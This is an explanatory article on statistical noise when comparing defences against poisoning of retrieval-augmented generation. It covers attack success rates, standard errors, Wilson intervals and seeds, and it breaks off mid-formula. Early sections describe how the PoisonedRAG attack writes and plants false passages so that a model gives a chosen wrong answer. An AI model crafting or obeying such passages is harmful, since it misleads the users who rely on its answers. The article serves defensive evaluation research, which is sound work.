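# Statistical noise in comparisons of defences for retrieval-augmented generation

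## How are defences for retrieval-augmented generation compared?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages fetched from a document collection, instead of relying only on its training. The collection may hold Wikipedia articles, news reports or a company's internal files. Outsiders can often edit or add to such sources, so an attacker can plant false passages in them. Researchers have proposed many defences against this poisoning and usually compare them by counting how often an attack still succeeds on about 100 questions.

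### One question under attack

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) explains its attack with the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" A RAG system answers this question in two steps. First, a model called a retriever turns the question and every passage in the collection into lists of numbers, with related texts getting similar numbers, and returns the passages that score closest to the question, typically five. The language model then receives the question and those passages and writes an answer. In a clean collection, one of the passages states that Sam Altman has been CEO since 2019, and the model answers "Sam Altman".

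The attacker wants the model to answer "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI. A poisoned passage must rank among the five that the retriever returns, and it must lead the model to the wrong answer. Zou and colleagues build each passage from two parts, one for each condition. GPT-4 writes a text of about 30 words that supports the false answer, such as a story in which Cook leaves Apple to run OpenAI. The attacker puts the question itself in front of this text, because no other text resembles the question more closely. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can optimise this opening part instead. The attacker adds five such passages per question to a collection of millions. They can take all five retrieved places, which keeps the passage about Altman from reaching the model.

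A question for which the attacker has chosen a wrong answer is a target question. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer:

ASR = target questions answered with the attacker's answer ÷ all target questions

Each question counts as either a success or a failure for the attack, and a lower attack success rate (ASR) is better for the defence. On Natural Questions, a question set with about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, Zou and colleagues measured an ASR of 97% with Google's PaLM 2 and no defence. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran the same attack on the same dataset with GPT-4o-mini and got 62%, which they attributed to different model settings. An ASR therefore applies only to the combination of model, collection and attack it was measured on.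 Rates from models of that generation are a poor guide to how vulnerable current systems are.

Papers also report utility, because a system that refused every question would have an ASR of zero but be useless. Utility is usually the share of questions the defended system answers correctly when nobody is attacking it. Many papers also report accuracy under attack.

### What the defences do

Poisoned passages written for the same question tend to resemble each other, and two of the defences exploit this. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters and removes a cluster whose members are suspiciously alike. It then has the model answer without any documents and discards the remaining passages that conflict with that answer. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) introduces RAGDefender, which clusters the passages to estimate how many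 are poisoned, then removes that number of the most mutually similar ones. RAGDefender is designed to run without extra calls to a language model.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a defence that limits the damage any single passage can do. It splits the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. The keyword variant extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and gives the model only the frequent ones for its final reply.

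RAGuard inspects the text of each passage. In the version by Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, the system retrieves 15 passages instead of five and cuts each into two chunks. It removes a passage if the chunks are unusually improbable under a language model, if they differ unusually in this respect, or if the passage is too similar to the question. (Another defence and a benchmark also carry the name RAGuard.)

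### The PoisonedRAG protocol

The test procedure that Zou and colleagues used for their attack became a template for testing defences. For each dataset it runs as follows:

1. Draw ten questions at random. They must be closed-ended, which means that each has a specific factual answer.
2. Have GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and check by hand that it really differs from the correct one.
3. Add five poisoned passages per question to the collection.
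4. Put each question to the system, which retrieves five passages. The model runs at temperature 0.1, a setting that leaves little randomness in its choice of words.
5. Count a success if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the reply as a substring.
6. Repeat the whole experiment ten times, each time leaving out the questions already used.

Each of the ten repetitions uses a different small batch of target questions, 100 in total. Zou and colleagues chose substring matching because an exact match would treat "Sam Altman" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" as different answers. They also scored the replies by reading them and judged the resulting rates similar, but substring matching could still introduce errors.

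Later papers adopted all or part of the protocol. Cheng and colleagues test a new defence on the same 100 questions and wrong answers for each dataset, with five poisoned passages per question. Kim and colleagues keep the definition of ASR, vary the number of poisoned passages from one to six times the number of ordinary ones, and run each experiment with ten random seeds. *GuardRAG* (2026), one of the most recent papers, still retrieves five passages by default and scores by substring, with Llama-2-13B as its default model.

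Zhang and colleagues departed from the template because they found that studies used different target questions, which made results hard to compare. They built a common set of 100 questions for each category of attack and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer counted as a success. They ran every test five times and reported the averages, but left out the variance because it was small.

Even with a shared template, a defence's ASR varies widely from paper to paper. Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG cuts attack success from over 90% to roughly 10%. Zhang and colleagues measured 31% for RobustRAG against the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions. Kim and colleagues measured 69% on the same dataset, using Google's Gemini as the model and four poisoned passages for every ordinary one. These figures do not contradict each other, since Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG for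 cases in which useful passages outnumber malicious ones. However, a reader cannot rank two defences by taking one number from each of two papers. Comparisons are usable only within a single table, where every defence is tested with the same questions, model and poisoned passages.

### How many questions the evaluations use

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) lists 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning, with the number of target questions each uses per dataset. Eleven use 100, including the evaluations of TrustRAG, RobustRAG, RAGDefender and RAGuard, and the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Two more, those of SecureCollaRAG and RAGForensics, use 50.

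Only four defences were always tested on more than 100 questions: GMTP on 200, RADAR on 500, RevPRAG on 1,500, and D-SCAN on 2,412 to 12,576, depending on the dataset. RAGuard-ZKIP (the other defence of that name) was tested on 33 to 190, and ReliabilityRAG on 100 to 500. Kumar and Sahaym give no number for PRA-RAG and DRS.

Most papers test on several datasets, so they use more questions in total than these figures. But they normally report a separate ASR for each dataset, model and attack, and each ASR is calculated from the smaller number of questions. With 100 questions, a difference of one percentage point corresponds to a different result on one question.

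The rows below are an example from a comparison by Zhou and colleagues, which used Natural Questions, the model Mistral-Nemo-12B and one poisoned passage per question. AstuteRAG is an earlier method that also draws on what the model can answer without documents.

| Defence | ASR | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 42% | 69% |
| RobustRAG (keyword) | 9% | 54% | 57% |
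| AstuteRAG | 10% | 69% | 72% |
| TrustRAG | 11% | 67% | 69% |

Ranked by ASR, the order is RobustRAG, AstuteRAG, TrustRAG, and each differs from the next by one question. Zhou and colleagues print the best scores in bold and show no uncertainty beside them. Some of their gaps are wider. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage, the same model and attack gave an ASR of 13% for TrustRAG, 24% for AstuteRAG and 27% for RobustRAG.

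### Four statistical terms

Every percentage in that table is a point estimate, a single number reported without its uncertainty. An invented example, smaller than any of the published studies, introduces the terms that describe this uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator draws 25 questions at random from a very large pool and the attack succeeds on five of them. The point estimate of the ASR is 20%. The evaluator wants to know the true value, which is the ASR over the whole pool, but has seen only 25 questions from it.

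The standard deviation measures how far individual results typically lie from their mean. Here the individual results are the questions, each scored 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, with a mean of 0.2. Five scores lie 0.8 above the mean and twenty lie 0.2 below it. Squaring these distances, averaging them and taking the square root gives

√((5 × 0.8² + 20 × 0.2²) ÷ 25) = 0.4, or 40 points.

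The standard error measures how far the estimate would typically lie from the true value if the evaluator repeated the study with newly drawn questions. For independent questions, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions, which here gives 0.4 ÷ √25 = 0.08, or 8 points. If the evaluator had drawn 100 questions and found the same rate, the standard deviation would still be 40 points, but the standard error would be 4 points. Papers often print either quantity after a plus-or-minus sign, so readers have to check which one it is.

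A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The simplest formula goes about two standard errors to each side of the estimate, which here gives roughly 4% to 36%. This formula is crude with so few questions, and a more careful one gives about 9% to 39%. If many evaluators repeated the study and each built an interval in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would cover the true value.

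### Two senses of a "meaningful" gap

When authors call the gap between two defences meaningful, they may mean that it is larger than chance would readily produce between two equally good defences. They may also mean that it is large enough to give someone who runs a RAG system reason to choose one defence over the other. This second claim depends on how much harm a successful attack does and how much the better defence reduces utility, so no statistical test can settle it.

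Whether a gap between two defences is distinguishable from chance is a separate question from whether it matters in practice. In an evaluation with 12,576 questions, the size of D-SCAN's largest dataset, a gap of one percentage point is about 126 questions. That gap could well be distinguishable from chance, yet an operator might ignore it if the better defence made the system slower or less accurate on ordinary questions. The operator of a medical information service might care a great deal about five fewer successful attacks per hundred, but a test on 100 questions may be too small to show whether the improvement is real.

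RobustRAG's lead over TrustRAG in the table above is only two questions, and another sample of questions could easily reverse it. Even if the lead were real, RobustRAG answers only 57% of the questions correctly without an attack, against 69% for TrustRAG, and many operators would not accept that drop in accuracy to lower ASR by two points.

By contrast, in Zhang and colleagues' results for the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, TrustRAG lowers the ASR from 62% to 5%. That is far more than chance could plausibly explain on 100 questions, and enough to matter to almost any operator. In the same comparison, a filter that removes improbable text lowers the ASR to 60%, and Zhang and colleagues call the effect of such detection methods negligible.

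## What does an average over iterations average?

Many papers on defences for RAG report an ASR averaged over several iterations or random seeds. Readers tend to trust such an average more than a single result, but whether they should depends on what changed between iterations. Papers use the word "iteration" for very different changes.

### Batches, runs and seeds

In the PoisonedRAG protocol, each iteration is a batch of ten target questions that the evaluator has not used before, with new wrong answers and new poisoned passages.

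In other evaluations, an iteration is a run, which repeats the test on the same questions. The evaluator may keep the same poisoned passages and only have the language model answer again. Its answers can still differ, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Or the evaluator may rerun the attack as well, so that each run tests the defence on new poisoned passages.

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Changing it affects only the steps that use random numbers. Depending on the program, a new seed may select new questions or only change the wording of the answers. If the retriever and the filter always give the same output for the same input, a new seed may change almost nothing.

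| What changes between iterations | What the average estimates | Where the spread comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The questions (batches) | ASR over all the questions used | Differences between questions, and random answers |
| The model's answers (runs) | ASR on these questions with these poisoned passages | Random answers |
| The answers and the poisoned passages (runs) | ASR on these questions against this attack method | Random answers, and differences in how the attack wrote its passages |
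| Almost nothing (seeds without effect) | The result of a single run | Almost nothing |

Many attacks also have their own iterations, which are unrelated to averaging. Kumar and Sahaym, for instance, ran an attacker that replaces words in a poisoned passage and checks whether the defence now lets it through, using up to 60 iterations and 500 queries per passage. These iterations together produce one passage and add no questions or repeated measurements to the evaluation.

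### Ten batches of ten are one test on 100 questions

When all batches have the same size, the mean of the batch scores equals the ASR on all the questions together. In an invented example, an attack succeeds on 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, 0, 1 and 1 questions in ten batches of ten. The mean of the batch scores is 10%, and so is the ASR on the full set, since the attack succeeded on ten of the 100 questions. Sorting the same questions into different batches of ten could change the individual scores but not the mean. The ten iterations therefore provide exactly as much information about the ASR as a single test on 100 questions.

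The batch scores vary a great deal because a batch of ten can only score in steps of ten points. If the true ASR is 10% and the questions are independent, the standard deviation of a batch score is

√(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 10) = 0.095, or 9.5 points.

About 35% of batches would then show no successful attack, and about 26% would show an ASR of 20% or more. The mean of ten batches varies much less, with a standard error of 9.5 ÷ √10 = 3.0 points. Treating the test as 100 separate questions gives the same figure, since √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100) = 0.03.

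The ten invented scores fit this well. Their standard deviation is 9.4 points, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 3.0 points. (The calculation divides the sum of squared distances by nine instead of ten, the usual correction when the mean comes from the same ten scores.)

### What a "±" can mean

An author could correctly report the result of this test as "10% ± 9.5" or "10% ± 3.0". The 9.5 is the standard deviation, which measures how far a single batch typically lies from the mean. The 3.0 is the standard error, which measures how far the mean typically lies from the true ASR. Adding batches shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged.

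The standard deviation over batches also depends on how the evaluator divided the questions. With five batches of 20, it would be 6.7 points instead of 9.5, although the questions, the mean and the standard error (6.7 ÷ √5 = 3.0) would be the same. This standard deviation is therefore a poor measure of how consistently a defence works.

A reader who mistakes a standard deviation for a standard error will think the test is less precise than it is. Suppose two defences have ASRs of 10% and 30%, each measured over ten batches of ten. The standard deviations are 9.5 and 14.5 points, so the 20-point gap looks doubtful if they are read as standard errors. The gap is large compared with the actual standard errors, which are 3.0 and 4.6 points.

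The opposite mistake makes small gaps look real. A reader who takes the 3.0 to be a standard deviation and divides it by √10 again gets 0.9 points. A three-point lead over another defence then looks like more than three standard errors, when it is no larger than the standard error of one of the two rates.

A correctly labelled "±" over batches at least reflects the choice of questions, because each batch has different ones. If the iterations are runs on the same questions, neither the standard deviation nor the standard error reflects that choice.

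### Two sources of variation

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. He splits the score on each question into two parts:

s = x + ε

Here s is the observed score, x is the average score the question would get over endless repetitions, and ε is the random difference between the two. Miller writes about tests of language models in general, but the formula also applies to attacks. The score s is then 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and x is the probability that it succeeds on that question.

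The uncertainty of the average score then has two sources as well. In terms of variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, Miller's formula for a test with n questions is

variance of the average = (variance of x + average variance of ε) ÷ n

The variance of x is large when some questions are much more vulnerable than others. The variance of ε measures the randomness that remains once the question is fixed. If the attack succeeds on a question with probability x, the variance of ε for that question is x(1 − x). This is zero if the attack always succeeds or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the attack succeeds half the time.

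With one answer per question, the two variances always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the ASR. An ASR of 10% on 100 questions therefore has a standard error of 3.0 points however the variation divides between the two sources. Two extreme cases, both invented, show what this means for repeated runs:

- The attack always succeeds on one question in ten and never on the others. Every run on the same 100 questions gives exactly the same ASR, so the spread between runs is zero.
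- The attack has a 10% chance of success on every question. The ASR then varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

In both cases, a single run estimates the ASR over the whole pool with a standard error of 3.0 points. A small spread between runs therefore means that the attack succeeds on about the same number of questions each time, usually because they are the same questions. Another set of questions could still give a different ASR.

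### What repeated answers can reduce

If the evaluator collects K answers to each question and averages them, the random part of the variance shrinks by a factor of K:

variance of the average = (variance of x + average variance of ε ÷ K) ÷ n

The variance of x stays the same, because repeated answers to one question give no information about questions the evaluator never asked. Only a larger n reduces its contribution.

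Miller illustrates this with questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of x is then 1/12 and the average variance of ε is 1/6. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and six reduce it by five ninths. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, however many answers are sampled. Once the random part is small compared with the variance of x, further answers barely reduce the total.

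This example favours repetition because many of its questions have highly uncertain outcomes. Repeated answers remove much less noise when an attack nearly always succeeds on some questions and nearly always fails on the rest.

Miller averages the K answers to each question, then calculates the standard error from those averages. Five answers to each of 100 questions thus give 100 values. Treating the 500 answers as independent results would be a mistake, because answers to the same question tend to agree.

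When the evaluator uses the same poisoned passages in every run, the average also leaves out the randomness in how the attack generated them. Another set of passages from the same attack might succeed on somewhat different questions. The average includes this variation only if the evaluator regenerates the passages between runs.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an evaluator tests a defence on 100 target questions. The attack succeeds on eight of them in every run, on another eight half the time, and on the remaining 84 never. The average ASR on these questions is therefore 12%.

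Runs can differ only on the eight uncertain questions. On average the attack succeeds on four of them, with a standard deviation of √(8 × 0.25) = 1.4 questions, or 1.4 points. About 93% of runs give an ASR between 10% and 14%. The mean of five runs has a standard error of 1.4 ÷ √5 = 0.6 points, so the evaluator might report an ASR of "12.0% ± 0.6".

Now suppose that the 100 questions came from a large pool with the same mix: 8% always fall to the attack, 8% fall half the time and 84% never fall. Another draw of 100 might easily contain five questions that always fall, or eleven. The parts of Miller's formula are

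variance of x = 0.08 × 1² + 0.08 × 0.5² − 0.12² = 0.0856

average variance of ε = 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02

With five answers per question, the standard error for new questions is

√((0.0856 + 0.02 ÷ 5) ÷ 100) = 0.030, or 3.0 points.

This is almost five times the 0.6 points calculated from the spread between runs.

| Runs on the same 100 questions | Standard error for these questions | Standard error for new questions |
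|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 0.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 0.3 points | 2.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.9 points |

Five runs provide most of the small benefit that repetition can bring here. Treating them as 500 independent results would give a standard error of 1.5 points, half the correct value.

### Which figure fits which claim

The standard deviation of 1.4 points is the right figure for reproducing the result with one run on the same questions. A second run that gives 10% or 14% would be no cause for concern. Two single runs typically differ by more, about 1.4 × √2 = 2.0 points.

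The standard error of 0.6 points is right when the 100 questions are the only ones of interest. For example, a company might want to know how often the attack succeeds on a fixed list of the questions its customers ask most often. In that case, more runs do make the answer more precise.

Research papers usually claim more than this. A claim that a defence lowers the ASR on Natural Questions is about the whole dataset, or questions like those in it, but the evaluator has tested only a sample. The standard error of 3.0 points is the right one for such a claim. Comparing two defences on the same questions needs a separate calculation, because both face the same mix of easy and hard targets.

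### Why lowering the temperature does not help

An evaluator can nearly eliminate the spread between runs by lowering the temperature until the model gives almost the same reply every time. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce variance.

In the worked example, a temperature of zero would give each of the eight uncertain questions the same outcome in every run. If the attack then always succeeds on four of them and never on the other four, the ASR is still 12% and the spread between runs is zero. The standard error for new questions is √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 100) = 0.032, or 3.2 points, which is the same as for one run at the original temperature and slightly worse than for the mean of five such runs. Averaging over runs can't reduce this error, because the randomness that was in the answers is now in the differences between questions.

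If the attacker's answer is slightly more likely than the alternatives on each of the eight questions, the attack succeeds on all eight at a temperature of zero, and the measured ASR is 16%. At its normal temperature, the system gives the attacker's answer only slightly more than 12% of the time.

Miller gives an example of each effect for true-or-false questions. When the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. When the probability is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score also rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

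The one good reason to test at a low temperature is that the deployed system uses it. Miller also suggests another way to remove the randomness when the model's whole answer is a single token (the unit of text it produces at each step), which is to use the probability of that token instead of sampling an answer. Evaluators can rarely do this for attacks on RAG, because the reply is free text and the attacker's answer may appear anywhere in it.

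### How much real runs differ

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, measured the spread between runs for six attacks on RAG systems, including their own, TabooRAG. They count an attack as successful when the system refuses to answer a harmless question, so their ASRs are not comparable with ASRs based on wrong answers. The spread still gives an idea of how much an ASR can change when an experiment is repeated.

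Li and colleagues ran each attack five times on each of the 27 combinations of three datasets and nine language models. The questions, their order, the models, the prompts and the settings stayed the same across the five runs. Attacks that generate or optimise their documents with some randomness did so again for each run. The researchers then repeated the analysis with Prompt-Guard, a filter against prompt injection. The table gives averages over the 27 combinations for the four attacks whose results varied. AuthChain's ASR before filtering is calculated here from the 27 published values.

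| Attack | ASR | Standard deviation between runs | ASR after filtering | Standard deviation after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabooRAG | 66.2% | 2.06 points | 62.1% | 2.05 points |
| PoisonedRAG (adapted to cause refusals) | 41.8% | 2.35 points | 25.2% | 1.51 points |
| AuthChain (adapted to cause refusals) | 41.0% | 2.10 points | 35.2% | 2.09 points |
| Jamming | 30.4% | 4.24 points | 7.2% | 0.36 points |

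If a single run has a standard deviation of 2.35 points, two single runs of the same attack on the same questions typically differ by about 3.3 points. An evaluator who generates new poison for each defence and runs each test once could therefore see a gap of two or three points between two identical defences. Averaging five runs reduces the standard error from this source to about 1.1 points.

The Jamming attack's results vary most. The attack builds a string of text by repeatedly picking a position at random and trying replacements there, so different searches can produce different strings. Li and colleagues link the larger spread to this search.

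Two attacks had a standard deviation of exactly zero. WDoS involves no randomness because it fills a fixed template with the target question. MutedRAG picks one of 100 harmful instructions at random for each document, but Li and colleagues used the same seed in every run, so it made the same picks each time. Different picks might well have changed the ASR. The zeros also suggest that the language models responded the same way whenever they received the same documents. If so, nearly all the spread in the table comes from the attacks rewriting their documents, and an evaluator who reused one set of poisoned passages would have seen hardly any spread.

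A low ASR can produce a small spread, as in the Jamming figures after filtering, where the filter blocks nearly every attack document and the ASR has little room to vary. Li and colleagues warn against reading the 0.36-point spread as a sign that the attack is stable. The same caution applies to strong defences, whose ASRs are often in single figures.

Five runs also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. For TabooRAG, the estimates range from 1.36 to 2.70 points across the 27 combinations. If the true value were 2.06 points for every combination, an estimate from five runs could easily lie anywhere between about 0.7 and 3.4 points. The range is therefore no evidence that the attack's results vary less against some models than others.

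### Seeds that change almost nothing

Kumar and Sahaym tested ten defences, most of them filters that decide which retrieved passages reach the language model. They used five seeds and evaluated every setting on 40 questions, with ten candidate passages per question. They state that the standard deviation over seeds does not measure precision, and they never report it alone.

Their reason is that the seeds barely changed which passages the filters received. They compared the sets of candidate passages under different seeds by dividing the number of passages that two sets share by the number that appear in either. The overlap was between 0.909 and 1.000, where 1.000 means identical sets. For example, two sets of 400 passages with an overlap of 0.909 share 381 passages. A filter that receives almost the same passages five times will produce almost the same results each time, which pushes the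 standard deviation towards zero whether the filter is excellent or useless.

Kumar and Sahaym measure uncertainty by resampling questions instead, using a bootstrap. They draw 40 questions at random from the 40 in the test, so that some appear more than once and others are missing, and keep each question's results from all five seeds. They then calculate the difference between two defences on this new set. The spread of the differences over 1,000 repetitions shows how much the result depends on which questions are in the test.

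The computer has to draw the five results for a question together, because drawing from 200 separate results would treat five near-copies of one result as independent evidence. If the seeds agreed completely, the standard error would be too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

### How defence papers report their repeats

The published results for TrustRAG look like single measurements. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to 0.01 for all models and report every ASR as a whole percentage, without a spread. Means over several runs on 100 questions would usually include fractions, such as 10.4%, so the tables are consistent with one answer per question. Repeated runs would probably have changed little at such a low temperature. The choice of questions still leaves an uncertainty of about three points in each of the ASRs for RobustRAG, AstuteRAG and TrustRAG on Natural Questions, which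 are 9%, 10% and 11%.

Kim and colleagues used ten seeds per experiment but give their headline results for RAGDefender as single figures without a spread. For example, they report that ASR fell from 89% to 2% with Google's Gemini on Natural Questions when poisoned passages outnumbered the others four to one. That drop is convincing whatever the seeds changed, but to judge a gap of a few points, a reader would need to know whether each seed changed the questions, the poisoned passages or only the model's answers.

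Zhang and colleagues found only a small variance over their five runs. Since every run used the same questions, this is good evidence that someone else could reproduce their figures with the same benchmark, but no evidence that a different 100 questions would rank the defences in the same order.

For other defences, the number of questions is easier to find than the number of repeats. Kumar and Sahaym's survey gives question counts for SeCon-RAG (100), which assembles a set of passages that do not conflict, and ReliabilityRAG (100 to 500), which looks for contradictions between passages. It has no column for repeats or the spread between them. The question counts are more useful for judging uncertainty, because repeated runs on the same 100 questions cannot remove the error that comes from having only 100.

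## How precise is one attack success rate from 100 questions?

An ASR of 10% on 100 independent questions has a standard error of 3.0 points. For rates near 50%, the standard error is enough to calculate a reasonable confidence interval. But good defences often score below 5%, where the usual method gives intervals that are too narrow or extend below zero.

### Where the standard error comes from

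Suppose the attack succeeds on a share p of all the questions in a large pool. A randomly drawn question then scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The squared distance from the mean is (1 − p)² in the first case and p² in the second, so the variance of one score is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent scores add up, so the number of successes on n questions has a variance of np(1 − p). The ASR is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Taking the square root gives

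standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

With 100 questions, the standard error is 5.0 percentage points for an attack success rate of 50%, 2.2 points for 5% and 1.0 point for 1%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

### Why the usual interval fails near 0%

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed rate. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages from repeated studies are approximately normally distributed if each study has enough independent questions. The evaluator uses the observed rate in the standard error formula because the true p is unknown.

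For 50 successful attacks on 100 questions, this normal interval runs from 40.2% to 59.8%, which is reasonable. For one successful attack, it runs from −1.0% to 3.0%, although a rate cannot be negative. For no successful attacks, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 100 questions are enough to show the defence is perfect. The interval also has zero width when the attack succeeds on every question.

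Cutting off the negative part does not solve the problem. A sample that happens to contain few successes gives both a low estimate and a small standard error, so the interval is too narrow when the estimate is too low. If the true ASR is 1%, 37% of samples of 100 questions contain no successful attack, and each of them gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which misses the true value.

### The Wilson interval

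The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this by calculating the standard error from the possible true rates. It contains every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate p̂, where the standard error is the one that p itself would produce:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p) ÷ n, with z = 1.96.

Solving this quadratic inequality for p gives the two ends of the interval:

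(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

To find the centre of the interval, the evaluator adds 1.92 successes and 1.92 failures to the results and recalculates the rate. For five successes on 100 questions, the centre is 6.92 ÷ 103.84 = 6.7%, and the interval extends 4.5 points to each side, from 2.2% to 11.2%. The observed 5% is closer to the lower end because the true rate has more room to be higher than to be lower.

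The next table shows how often each method's 95% interval, computed from 100 independent questions, would contain the true ASR. The figures are illustrative calculations from the binomial distribution, not published results.

| True ASR | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 92% |
| 2% | 87% | 95% |
| 5% | 88% | 97% |
| 10% | 93% | 94% |
| 50% | 94% | 94% |

The Wilson interval's coverage is not exactly 95% either, because a count can only change in whole steps, but it stays close to 95% throughout. The Wilson intervals below can serve as a reference when reading published ASRs.

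| Successful attacks | Out of 50 questions | Out of 100 questions | Out of 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.04% to 1.1% |
| 5 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 0.4% to 2.3% |
| 10 | 11.2% to 33.0% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| 50 | 92.9% to 100% | 40.4% to 59.6% | 7.7% to 12.9% |

An ASR of 10% appears in all three columns, as 5 out of 50, 10 out of 100 and 50 out of 500. Its interval is 17 percentage points wide with 50 questions, 12 with 100 and 5 with 500.

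### What an ASR of 0% establishes

Zhou and colleagues also tested TrustRAG against the Jamming attack, in which an attacker plants a single document to make the system refuse to answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions with three refusal messages. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 23%, 22% and 20% of the questions. With TrustRAG, it succeeded on 1%, 0% and 2%.

The 0% is strong evidence that the defence works against this attack. If the true ASR were still 22%, the chance of no successes on 100 questions would be less than one in ten billion. But the attack may still succeed occasionally. The probability of no successes on 100 independent questions is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, where p is the true ASR. This is 37% for a true ASR of 1%, 13% for 2% and 5% for 3%. For the same reason, the three results are no evidence that TrustRAG handles the second refusal message better than the other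 two.

The upper limit of the Wilson interval is 3.7%. At that rate, an attacker who poisoned 10,000 similar questions would succeed on 370. The rule of three, a common shortcut, gives an upper limit of 3 ÷ n, or 3% here. This limit is lower because the rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, whereas a two-sided interval allows about 2.5% on each. An evaluator would need at least 381 questions with no successful attacks to bring the Wilson limit below 1%.

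### Simulations with a known true rate

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well such intervals work for small evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They calculated intervals for each test by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. Across five runs with different seeds, the standard errors of the results were about 0.1 points or less.

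With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time. This average includes many true rates near the middle of the scale, where the normal interval works well. For strong defences, with true ASRs between 1% and 5%, the calculated coverage is only 63% to 88%.

Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the questions, also covered the true rate too rarely. Resampling 100 failed attacks can only produce 100 failed attacks, so a bootstrap interval for an ASR of 0% again has no width.

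Two methods, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, performed well at all four sizes. The Bayesian method starts by treating every true rate as equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. After k successes on n questions, the updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the interval contains its middle 95%. For five successes on 100 questions, it gives 2.2% to 11.2%, the same as Wilson to one decimal place. The starting assumption does not fit a field where good defences have low attack success rates. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from narrower distributions, including one centred on about 17%, the Bayesian intervals were somewhat too wide in small tests, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of questions grew.

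A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage for independent questions, but it is wider. For five successes on 100 questions, it runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval instead, and standard statistical software can calculate both.

### When the normal interval is good enough

For language model evaluations with a large number of questions, Miller recommends the normal interval and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval usually works when its assumptions hold, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. However, Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a number of questions above which the normal interval becomes safe, and argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large tests.

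How closely the normal and Wilson intervals agree depends on the number of successful attacks as well as the number of questions. With five successes on 500 questions, an attack success rate (ASR) of 1%, the normal interval is 0.1% to 1.9% and the Wilson interval is 0.4% to 2.3%. At an ASR of 10% on the 12,576 questions of D-SCAN's largest dataset, both methods give 9.5% to 10.5%. For the typical test with 100 questions and an ASR in single figures, the Wilson interval is the better choice.

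Miller's standard error works for fractional scores, whereas the Wilson formula is only meant for scores of 0 and 1. Fractional scores arise when the evaluator collects several answers to each question. For example, a question on which the attack succeeds in two runs out of five has a score of 0.4. Miller points out that using p(1 − p) for fractional scores tends to make the intervals too wide.

### Questions that share poisoned passages

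All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, point out that this may not hold for PoisonedRAG tests. In their evaluation, the 100 questions form ten groups of ten, and each group shares one collection containing 50 poisoned passages, five per question. If two questions in a group are about the same film, the retriever might return passages written for the first when the system answers the second, so the two outcomes would not be independent.

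Statisticians call such groups clusters. If outcomes within a cluster tend to agree, 100 questions contain less information than 100 independent ones. Miller recommends a clustered standard error in this case:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

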